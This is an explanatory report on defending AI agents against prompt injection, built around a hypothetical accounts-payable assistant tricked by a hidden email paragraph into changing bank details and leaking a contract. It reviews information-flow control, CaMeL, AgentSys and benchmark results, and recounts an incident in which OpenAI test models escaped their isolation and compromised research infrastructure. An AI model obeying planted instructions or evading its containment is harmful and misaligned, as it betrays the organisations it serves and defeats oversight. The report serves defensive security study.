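- It changes state (for example by editing a record) or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three capabilities should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The SANS and AWS guidance uses Willison's version of the three capabilities and recommends designs in which no single component has them all.

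The accounts-payable assistant has all three capabilities under both versions of the rule. If the manufacturer took away its ability to send email, it could no longer leak the contract and would satisfy Willison's version. But it could still follow the instructions in the hidden paragraph and change the bank details, because that attack doesn't require sending data out. Meta's version covers this attack because editing a record counts as changing state.

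Removing the other properties is less practical, because the mailbox has to stay open to outsiders and the assistant could not prepare a payment without the supplier records. The manufacturer could split the job between two agents, so that one reads the email and the other has access to the payment system but never sees the email. This works only if the first agent cannot pass free text to the second, because that text could contain the attacker's instructions as well as the invoice number.

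Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or a user who approves a warning without reading it. The rule is also rather crude, because it treats sending a contract to the supplier who signed it the same as sending it to a criminal. Telling these apart requires tracking the data.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, labels data and blocks forbidden flows. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, describes the technique's main purpose in agents as stopping untrusted data from gaining unauthorised influence over important actions.

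Labels usually cover confidentiality (who may read the data) and integrity (how far to trust it). *SPA* (2026) traces these properties to two classic security models. Bell–LaPadula keeps secrets from reaching unauthorised people, and Biba keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs.

A label can be a pair (R, t), as in *APPA* (2026), a recent design for agents. R is the set of people who may read the data, and t is its level of trust, for example "suspicious" or "trusted", with suspicious the lower. When the agent combines data labelled (R₁, t₁) with data labelled (R₂, t₂), the result has the label

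(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

When an agent combines two sources, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy source. If the clerk, the lawyer and the supplier may read a contract, and the clerk and the treasurer may read a cash forecast, only the clerk may read a summary of the two. As the agent reads more, its label can become stricter but never relaxes by itself.

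Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced which words of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore argues that the only safe assumption at present is the *union rule*, under which the output carries the labels of everything the model has read. Combining the restrictions shrinks the set of permitted readers, which is why the formula uses an intersection. The rule also covers paraphrases, so if an attacker asks the model to restate the contract's prices in its own words, the new text still carries the contract's restrictions.

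The monitor then compares the labels with a policy each time the model calls a tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two policies and consider them enough for most practical situations:

- **Trusted action.** The model may take an action with real consequences only if everything in its context is trusted. The values it passes to the tool must also be trusted wherever the policy requires it.
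- **Permitted flow.** The model may send data to a set of recipients S only if every recipient is an authorised reader, or S ⊆ R.

A tool that sends data outside has to satisfy either the trusted-action policy or the rule that every recipient must be on the list of readers. If a clerk asks the assistant to send a contract to an outside lawyer who is not on the list, the trusted-action policy allows it as long as the assistant has read nothing suspicious. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, the trusted-action policy no longer allows this, so every recipient must be on the list.

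The mathematical guarantee behind these checks holds only if the data is labelled correctly and the policies are suitable. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also assume that the tools, the user and the planning model are trustworthy, and that attackers act only through the data. If the model leaked a contract on its own, before reading anything suspicious, the leak would pass the trusted-action check. Information-flow control therefore protects mainly against outsiders, and the manufacturer still depends on narrow permissions and human approval to guard against the model itself.

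The union rule can also make an agent useless. If the assistant processes forty emails in one session, its context contains information about forty suppliers, and perhaps no outsider is allowed to read all of it. The assistant could then no longer reply to anyone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion". Starting a fresh session for each email would avoid much of the problem in this example. Researchers are also trying to measure how much each input influenced an output, so that labels could be less restrictive, but they haven't solved this yet.

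### How CaMeL keeps untrusted data away from the planner

An agent that reads untrusted emails quickly loses permission to do anything important. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, avoids this by keeping the emails away from the model that makes the plan. *From Agent Traces to Trust* summarises this as isolating control flow (the order of the steps) from data flow (the information that passes through them).

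CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier two-model "dual LLM" pattern. As Kolluri and colleagues describe it, software stores untrusted tool results in variables. The planning model can refer to a variable by name and pass it to a tool, but never sees its contents. A second, quarantined model can read the contents and answer questions about them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that an interpreter, an ordinary program, enforces the security policy as it carries out the plan step by step.

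For an invoice, the process could look like this:

1. The finance department gives a trusted instruction to process new invoices.
2. The planning model turns it into a fixed series of steps without seeing any email.
3. The interpreter fetches an email and stores its text in a variable.
4. The quarantined model reads the text and fills in a form with the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount.
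5. The interpreter looks up the supplier's record and prepares a payment to the account listed there.

The hidden paragraph gets as far as step 4. It may cause the quarantined model to enter the wrong amount. But that model has no tools, and the plan contains no step for changing bank details or forwarding a contract, so the attacker cannot add an action.

The limitation is that the plan cannot depend on what the emails contain. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task *data-independent* if a single sequence of actions completes it whatever the data. Processing a standard invoice is nearly data-independent, but "Deal with whatever this supplier is asking for" is not, because the right action depends on the request.

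Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a more flexible system. Its quarantined model can return answers in a restricted format, such as a choice from a fixed list. The manufacturer could use this to sort emails into "invoice", "change of details" and "other". A malicious email might end up in the wrong group, but every group leads to a procedure that the manufacturer has already approved. The planner can also open a variable and read the full text, but its context then becomes untrusted and the monitor restricts what it may do.

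Kolluri and colleagues add another option, *endorsement*, in which a person declares a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. In their example, a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items that each require a consequential action, and the person can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten actions. But a clerk who endorses the whole supplier email because the invoice looks normal also endorses the white text, which the clerk cannot see. It would be safer to let the clerk endorse only a value the software has extracted, such as the new account number, after checking it with the supplier.

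### The accounts-payable assistant with the controls in place

The manufacturer can stop this attack without adopting CaMeL. Suppose it keeps a single model that reads the email directly, but adds labels and a reference monitor and starts a new session for each message. Suppose also that the model fully obeys the hidden paragraph.

The email's label marks it as untrusted but doesn't restrict who may read it, because the email contains none of the manufacturer's secrets. The contract is trusted, and only the finance staff and the supplier's registered contact may read it. Once the assistant has opened both, its context has the contract's short list of readers and the email's low level of trust.

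The model now tries to forward the contract. The trusted-action policy does not allow this because the context is suspicious, and the permitted-flow policy does not allow it because the attacker's address is not among the authorised readers, so the monitor blocks the action.

The model then submits a request to replace the bank account number. The permitted-flow policy doesn't apply, because the new number stays inside the company. The trusted-action policy blocks the change, because both the decision to make it and the new number come from a suspicious email. The monitor passes the request to a clerk, who phones the supplier and learns that it has not changed banks.

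The manufacturer has to decide how to classify the other tools. If preparing a payment counted as a consequential action, the trusted-action policy would block every invoice that arrived by email. The manufacturer can reasonably treat it as routine, because the money goes to the account already on record and a clerk must still release it. The assistant could then do the following after reading an email from outside:

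| Request | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the supplier and compare the invoice with the contract price | Access limited to one supplier | Allowed |
| Prepare a payment to the account on record | Routine action; a clerk releases the money | Allowed |
| Answer a question from the supplier's registered contact | Permitted flow | Allowed |
| Send the contract to the supplier's registered contact | Permitted flow | Allowed |
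| Send the contract to any other outside address | Permitted flow | Refused |
| Change bank details or a contact address | Trusted action | A clerk decides |

The assistant keeps most of its usefulness. A clerk now has to spend time on genuine changes of bank details, but suppliers probably don't change banks often, and a careful company would want to confirm such changes anyway.

The fraudulent invoice may still lead the assistant to prepare a payment for goods that nobody ordered, because preparing payments is its job and the labels don't show that the invoice is false. The money would go to the real supplier instead of the attacker, and the manufacturer would have to ask for it back. A program that matches invoices to orders could prevent the payment.

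## How well have those controls worked?

In laboratory tests, some controls outside the model have stopped nearly all prompt injections, though the strictest ones also stopped much of the agent's legitimate work. The evidence from real organisations is weaker and consists mainly of attacks that researchers analysed afterwards, a serious containment failure at OpenAI, and an IBM survey of companies that had suffered data breaches.

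### Tests on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do routine work while reading material that contains planted instructions. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 injection tasks, set in simulated versions of a bank, a travel service, an office workspace and the messaging service Slack. Researchers record both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent could resist every attack by refusing to do any work.

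Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, compared ten existing defences with their own system, AgentSys. All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text for the model) | 59.9% | 45.4% | 35.2% |
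| PIGuard (tries to detect injections) | 43.3% | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| Progent (checks each tool call against a policy) | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% |
| IsolateGPT (keeps each application separate) | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that hides untrusted text from the planning model, stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with no defence.

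This result may understate CaMeL's performance. Wen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and CaMeL's planner must plan the procedure before it sees any data, so using a small model probably handicaps it more than most systems. CaMeL completed slightly more tasks under attack than without attacks, which suggests differences of a few percentage points mean little. For the same reason, AgentSys's small lead over the undefended agent is not good evidence that it makes agents more useful.

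AgentSys is less rigid than CaMeL. Before the main agent calls a tool, it declares what information it wants back, such as an invoice number and an amount. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns that information, and ordinary software rejects any answer that isn't in a valid format. The main agent can use the answer to decide what to do next, but it never sees the raw result.

A worker may need to call further tools, and a second language model has to approve any call that would change something. That model receives the user's request and a list of earlier calls, but not the email. If it rejects the call, another model removes from the email anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

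Wen and colleagues also tested the parts of AgentSys separately. Keeping raw text away from the main agent reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 2.2% without the checking models, although the agent then completed only 56.1% of ordinary tasks. With the checks but no separation, the rate was 8.6%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from how the system divides the work, and less from a model's judgement about what looks suspicious.

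Separation probably helps because, before each new step, an ordinary agent rereads everything it has collected. In tasks that took four tool calls, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 60.5% of the time if the malicious text arrived with the first result, but 5.9% if it arrived with the third.

### Attackers who know the defence

The figures in the table come from a standard attack that was not designed to beat AgentSys. Wen and colleagues then wrote an attack by hand that targeted the information workers send back, and automated another by having a language model keep rewriting attacks in response to failures. The overall attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 1.4% with the handwritten attack and 2.1% with the automated one.

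These overall rates are simple averages of the four settings, and most of the successful attacks were in banking. The banking rate rose from 2.8% to 5.6% and then to 6.9%, which is about one attempt in fourteen. The accounts-payable assistant is more like the banking agent than the travel agent, and a criminal can make many attempts on it by email.

AgentSys is vulnerable when the worker has to return text, as its designers acknowledge. If the main agent asks for a supplier's name, an attacker can put an instruction inside the name. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by asking for a supplier number instead and having software reject anything that isn't a number.

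Other defences may also look better in tests than they would against a determined attacker. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated methods to search for effective wording, while evaluations of defences relied mainly on handwritten templates. They also tested eight defences on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. None was trustworthy, useful and fast all at once, and some kept the agent safe by refusing so early that it couldn't do complex tasks.

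### What "provable" security covers

CaMeL's 0% shows only that the attacks in this test failed. Designs like CaMeL also aim for stronger assurance by proving that certain attacks cannot succeed, however the attacker words them. The proof assumes that the policy is right, the labels are correct, the enforcement software has no relevant bugs and every action passes through that software. Under those conditions, nothing in an untrusted email can cause an action that the policy forbids.

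A proof is valuable because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. A proof about the assistant could establish that no email will cause it to send a contract to an unregistered address. It would not establish that the assistant reads the invoice amount correctly, because preparing a payment is an allowed action and the amount comes from the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about malicious data that corrupts the values an agent passes to a tool, even when the agent follows none of the attacker's instructions.

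AgentSys has no guarantee comparable to CaMeL's, because text fields can carry instructions and one of its checks depends on a language model. Its low attack success rate is a measured result, so a new attack could change it. The main worry with CaMeL is whether a real organisation can meet the conditions of its proof.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* looks at eleven attacks on AI products, published in 2024 and 2025, and identifies which of its five security principles each attack violated.

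One attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email. The attacker sent the user a message containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of it, Copilot searched for private information and hid it in a link that looked harmless. Clicking the link sent the information to the attacker. Copilot had more access than it needed to summarise one message, and nothing checked whether the user had authorised the extra search.

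Another attack affected ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory, which stores a user's preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The main failure was in tamper resistance, because outside content could alter memory that the system trusted.

The paper classifies three of the attacks slightly differently in its summary table and its descriptions, so the totals depend on which one counts:

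| Principle | Attacks violating it, according to the summary table | According to the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Designing for human error | 2 | 1 |

The perfect score for information flow is less impressive than it looks because the principle is so broad. It forbids outsiders' text from influencing things it shouldn't and private data from going where it shouldn't, and almost every successful prompt injection involves at least one of these.

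The choice of cases also limits what they can show. Ten of the eleven come from Embrace the Red, the blog of security researcher Johann Rehberger, which the paper also lists as an author affiliation. All eleven attacks succeeded, and there is no comparison group of agents that followed the principles, so the cases don't show how often attackers would have succeeded even when the principles were followed.

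Finding a rule that would have stopped an attack is also much easier after learning how the attack worked. A better test would set the rules first, let outsiders attack the system, and measure how much legitimate work the system could still do. AgentDojo comes closer to this, but it uses simulated workplaces.

Some of the remedies are also incomplete. For Copilot, the paper suggests filtering suspicious links and requiring human approval before the agent accesses sensitive data, but it acknowledges that nobody can list every safe web address. In another case, a malicious web page led ChatGPT Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, to copy a user's personal details from one site to another. The paper argues against asking users to approve every page, because they may lack the knowledge or patience to judge. It recommends isolation or information-flow control instead, but says building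 these for AI models is still an open problem.

Still, similar weaknesses appeared in products from several companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it's plausible that better system design would prevent many attacks, although we can't tell from eleven cases how many.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious evidence against relying on containment is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. The company was testing the cyber abilities of several models in environments meant to be isolated from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the models got around the isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face. No outside attacker was directing the models, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

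The separate test environments shared a service, which undermined their isolation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says the agents communicated with each other through this service and gained wider network access than anyone had intended. They eventually obtained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

This account does not depend entirely on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI (2026) says that early in its response it began working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. Two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, worked on a separate assessment of how the models behaved.

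OpenAI had reduced the models' own safeguards for the tests, so the isolation had to work largely without help from the models' training. Nadella wants companies to plan for this situation. The isolation failed, even though OpenAI has far more technical expertise than most deployers.

Some people conclude that containment will become less effective as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find a weakness in anything built to confine it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses this objection, citing a September 2026 post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, and replies that the incident shows a badly implemented boundary, not that all boundaries are ineffective. OpenAI's setup broke three of the paper's principles: it did not check every route out, it let information pass between environments that should have been separate, and it gave the agents more access than their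 work required. A proper implementation would have to cover shared services and indirect routes as well as direct connections.

The reply is correct that one faulty container doesn't prove that every container will fail. But this defence of the principles is too easy. An escape almost always means that some route went unchecked, so complete mediation will look like the right principle after every failure. The harder question is whether engineers can find all the routes before the agent does. The paper accepts that this is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

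The incident is less worrying for the accounts-payable assistant than for a programming agent. OpenAI was testing models on their ability to attack computer systems. The assistant cannot run code, and it has four connections that an administrator can examine one by one. A very capable model might still find a flaw in the payment software, but it would have far fewer ways to look for one. The case for containment is therefore strongest for agents with narrow jobs and weakest for capable agents that need to write programs, install software and use the internet.

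### IBM's survey of breached companies

IBM publishes an annual report on the cost of data breaches, based on research by the Ponemon Institute. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives three figures that seem to show a large benefit from controls:

- About one in five organisations had an AI-related breach, meaning an attack on an AI model or application.
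- Of those, 92% lacked proper AI access controls.
- Of all the organisations, 40% used access controls on AI models and data.

Suppose all three figures refer to the same kind of access control. Out of every 100 organisations, 40 have controls and 60 do not. Twenty have an AI-related breach, of which 92%, or 18.4, lack controls and the other 1.6 have them. The breach rates are then:

- **Without controls:** 18.4 ÷ 60 ≈ 31%
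- **With controls:** 1.6 ÷ 40 = 4%

On these numbers, organisations without access controls had AI-related breaches almost eight times as often as those with them, but this doesn't show that the controls caused the difference.

The first problem is that one figure concerns "proper" access controls and the other concerns any access controls. A company that protects its model with a shared password could count as using controls but still lack proper ones. If only 8% of all the organisations had proper controls, the breach rate would be 20% both with them (1.6 ÷ 8) and without them (18.4 ÷ 92), so the apparent benefit would disappear.

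The answers are also self-reported, often about an embarrassing failure. Someone whose company has just had an AI-related breach has an obvious reason to decide that its controls weren't proper, while someone whose company had equally weak controls but no such breach may never have looked at them closely.

Confounding is another problem, since companies with access controls probably differ in other ways that affect their risk. They may have larger security teams, train their staff better or keep AI away from their most valuable data. Any of these could reduce breaches even if the access controls did nothing. The bias could also run in the other direction, because companies that use AI most heavily may have both more controls and more chances for something to go wrong.

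The study included only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach, which excluded any company whose controls had prevented them all. The 31% and 4% figures are therefore not estimates of an ordinary company's risk. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), an independent reading of the full report, adds that the sample was not random and that the researchers believe it over-represents companies with more mature security programmes. It also notes that IBM sells identity and security products that the findings favour.

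IBM sometimes claims more than this evidence supports. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) quotes the report as describing AI incidents "driven by basic enforcement gaps". A survey like this cannot establish that such gaps caused the incidents, though they may well have caused many of them.

IBM's survey (2026) gives more useful evidence about where attackers got in. The most common causes of AI-related breaches were compromised applications, plug-ins or interfaces between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), which a company could easily overlook if it worried only about the model. Prompt injection was less common but cost more, averaging $5.89 million per incident against $4.37 million for compromised applications and plug-ins.

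AI-related breaches also seem to be growing more common. The year before, IBM (2025) reported them at 13% of organisations, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. However, each edition studies different organisations, so some of the change may come from who took part.

None of this tests the more advanced controls. In the survey, access controls include multifactor authentication and permissions based on a person's job. These stop unauthorised people from using an AI system, but they don't prevent an authorised agent from obeying a malicious email. The manufacturer's assistant could have access controls that meet IBM's definition and still send the contract to a stranger.

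### What the controls cost

Many organisations have not adopted even basic measures. Only 46% of organisations in IBM's study protected the credentials that software and agents use in their AI systems, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Some of this may be neglect, but controls also have real costs.

Defences can make an agent less useful. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed fell from 63.5% to 30.0% with CaMeL. PIGuard, which tries to detect injections, stopped almost as many attacks as AgentSys, but the agent using it completed only 16.4% of tasks while under attack. An attacker could exploit this by sending emails just to make the assistant stop working. AgentSys's results suggest that such large losses are avoidable.

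People may also switch off controls they find inconvenient. One of the eleven attacks used a malicious support ticket to steal secrets through Cursor, an AI code editor. It worked only if the developer had disabled human approval for the ticketing tool or let the agent run automatically.

Wen and colleagues measured how much text the models processed during the tests. The undefended agent used 0.82 million tokens, AgentSys used 3.25 million (about four times as many), and CaMeL used 6.09 million (more than seven times as many). The extra expense would hardly matter for a few hundred invoices a month, but it could for a service that handles millions of requests.

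Over a long session, labels can spread to everything an agent handles. This "label explosion" can leave the agent unable to reply to anyone. Labelling smaller units would help, but designers have to decide whether to label a whole conversation, each message or each web page.

Administrators can also allow exceptions, such as releasing one price from a confidential contract. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls authorising exceptions securely a longstanding challenge. For example, the manufacturer might relax its restrictions for emails with a digital signature showing that they came from the supplier's account. But a signed email could still be unsafe, because a criminal might have taken over the account.

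Software enforces a rule as written, even if the person who wrote it meant something else. The manufacturer's rule might allow contracts to go only to the supplier's registered contact. If that person has left to join a competitor and nobody has updated the record, the monitor will still let the contract go to them. It will also block the contract from going to the supplier's new lawyer, who is entitled to see it.

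Automatically translating written instructions into formal rules has the same problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that ordinary language is too ambiguous for anyone to check directly that the rules always match the instructions. A test can find mismatches, but passing it doesn't prove there are none.

An organisation may also need to enforce the same policy in several places. An agent could send a file through an email tool, a web page or a typed command, and software that monitors network connections may not detect that the file is a contract. Each tool therefore needs a check that takes into account what the tool is doing.

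Token counts leave out the engineering work of setting up and maintaining these controls. For the accounts-payable assistant, somebody would have to label the data in four systems, restrict individual fields in the supplier records, decide which actions need a clerk, and test the rules after every software update. A general office assistant would take much more work because its permissions have to change with each task.

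## How well does alignment hold when someone tries to manipulate the model?

The best models now resist nearly all known prompt injections. They do less well against attackers who can keep revising an attack, and nobody can predict how a model will respond to a new kind of attack. A defence inside the model still appeals to deployers daunted by labels, policies and reference monitors, because the model's developer builds it.

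Jailbreaking is a related problem. Natanzi and Tang (2026) explain in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that it usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies, for instance by helping with a weapon. The user is normally the one doing it, but in the supplier example the user is innocent, and a request to forward a contract isn't dangerous in itself. A model that reliably refuses to discuss weapons could therefore still send the contract to a criminal.

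### Ranking instructions by source

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text that a model reads by priority. The builder's standing instructions come first and the user's request second. Emails, web pages and tool results come last, and ideally have no authority of their own. Developers train the model on examples where the levels conflict and reward it for following the higher one. The model learns to recognise where a sentence seems to come from and to give less weight to commands from lower levels.

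The accounts-payable assistant still has to work out which requests in an email fall within the job the finance department gave it. Training gives the model a strong tendency to get this right, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Wang and colleagues trace the failures to competition for the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text affects what the model writes next. An injection can draw attention away from the builder's instructions. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues call the result "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality* (2026). According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, researchers still don't know how to define the separation of instructions from data precisely, let alone how to build a useful model that provably maintains it.

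OpenAI's recent results suggest that the lowest level of the hierarchy is the hardest to enforce. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI scored its GPT-6 Sol model as 99.99% robust to direct injections but 97.13% robust to indirect ones. At those rates, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeds, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. The supplier email is an indirect attack, so the lower score applies to the manufacturer.

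### Training on examples of attacks

Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks. One method is SecAlign, which Meta has used to train a model of its own. Each example includes a task with an injection planted in the data, one answer that sticks to the task and another that follows the injection. The model learns to prefer the first answer. Developers hope that after enough examples it will also resist attacks that weren't in the training set.

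More attack examples don't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

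The researchers then retrained the model on each collection separately and tested it against three attacks it had not been trained on. At its worst, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools reusing a few tricks in different words, so that the model mostly learned to resist those tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

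PIPETTE was more successful. It rewards the attack tool for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On the AgentDojo benchmark, standard attacks against the trained agent worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. The trained Qwen3-4B model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%. However, attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

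OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) takes the search for new attacks further with an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. This should keep the training examples useful as the defender improves. But it prepares the model only for attacks that GPT-Red can find, and a person may think of others.

### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate model that sorts text into categories, such as safe and unsafe. An input classifier would read the supplier's email before the assistant does, and an output classifier would read the assistant's reply or proposed tool call. Both learn from examples of harmless and harmful text, and a deployer can add them without retraining the main model.

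A classifier estimates how closely something resembles the bad examples, whereas a reference monitor applies an exact rule. The most damaging emails may not resemble those examples at all. A fraudulent notice of new bank details can be word for word the same as a genuine one. Making the classifier stricter would catch more fraud but also block more emails from real suppliers.

A detector that discards a suspicious email also discards any legitimate content in it, such as an invoice. Help Net Security reports that in one test with Qwen3-4B, the detection tool PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of the users' real tasks.

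In some products, Anthropic uses "probes" to inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 model argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If that were true, the failure rates would multiply, and two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. But an attacker who combines text that fools the model with text that fools the screening can succeed far more often than this calculation suggests.

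### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published the best-known test of these methods, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The study covered twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically using a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

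Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker respond to each defence, using automated search and human volunteers. For most of the twelve, the success rate rose above 90%:

- **Instructions to the model.** Spotlighting (marking untrusted text) and a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
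- **Training on attacks.** Meta's SecAlign model went from 2% to 96% on AgentDojo. StruQ, a related method, failed in every case tested.
- **Detectors.** Three of the four input and output filters let through more than 90% of attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.
- **Hidden checks.** MELON compares the agent's behaviour with a second run that leaves out the user's request. Attackers beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time when they did.

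People were better than automated search at manipulating models. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and they collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

The study's conditions favoured the attackers. They had plenty of computing power, and those attacking the detectors could see how confident the detector was, which a criminal emailing a manufacturer normally couldn't. The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost. They used different tests for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best of the twelve. They still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

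Those allowances don't easily explain the jump from 2% to 96%. The 2% figure measured SecAlign against one set of attacks, but readers could easily have taken it for a measure of how secure the model was overall. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can never prove a defence robust, and can at best show that people tried very hard to break it and failed.

### Rates for the latest models

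Anthropic cites this study as a reason for testing its models against adaptive attackers. Its July 2026 system card for Opus 5 contains some of the most detailed figures available. Some come from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government AI institutes built with the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark follows a large public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants looked for injections that would make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

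The other set comes from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that attacks programming agents. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In both sets, the models could reason before acting.

| Test | Could attackers adapt? | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPI, 1 attempt | No, fixed attacks | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| IPI, up to 15 attempts | No, fixed attacks | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Partly | 7.03% of attempts; 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios |
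| The same, with probes | Partly | 2.09% of attempts; 15 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 scenarios |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on indirect prompt injection, with attacks succeeding 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Anthropic ran this comparison. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and the publicly available versions of its competitors' models, which if anything should have favoured the competitors.

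In the coding tests, a single attack on Opus 5 failed more than 99% of the time, but an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. The probes reduced that to a tenth of the scenarios. On both the old model and the new one, they stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so they add real protection but are far from a complete second barrier.

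Shade also wasn't as adaptive as it could have been. Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack.

The ranking of models changes with the test. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on indirect prompt injection (IPI), with attackers succeeding against it 5.9% of the time within 15 attempts. It did better on coding without probes, where attackers succeeded in 7 scenarios, compared with 13 for Opus 5.

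Results also depend on how the agent interacts with its environment. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Browser agents have improved quickly since then. Attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A manufacturer that runs the same model in different software can't assume the same result.

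Gray Swan has since started publishing its own comparisons. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, failed 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A deployer's choice of model therefore greatly affects its exposure to prompt injection.

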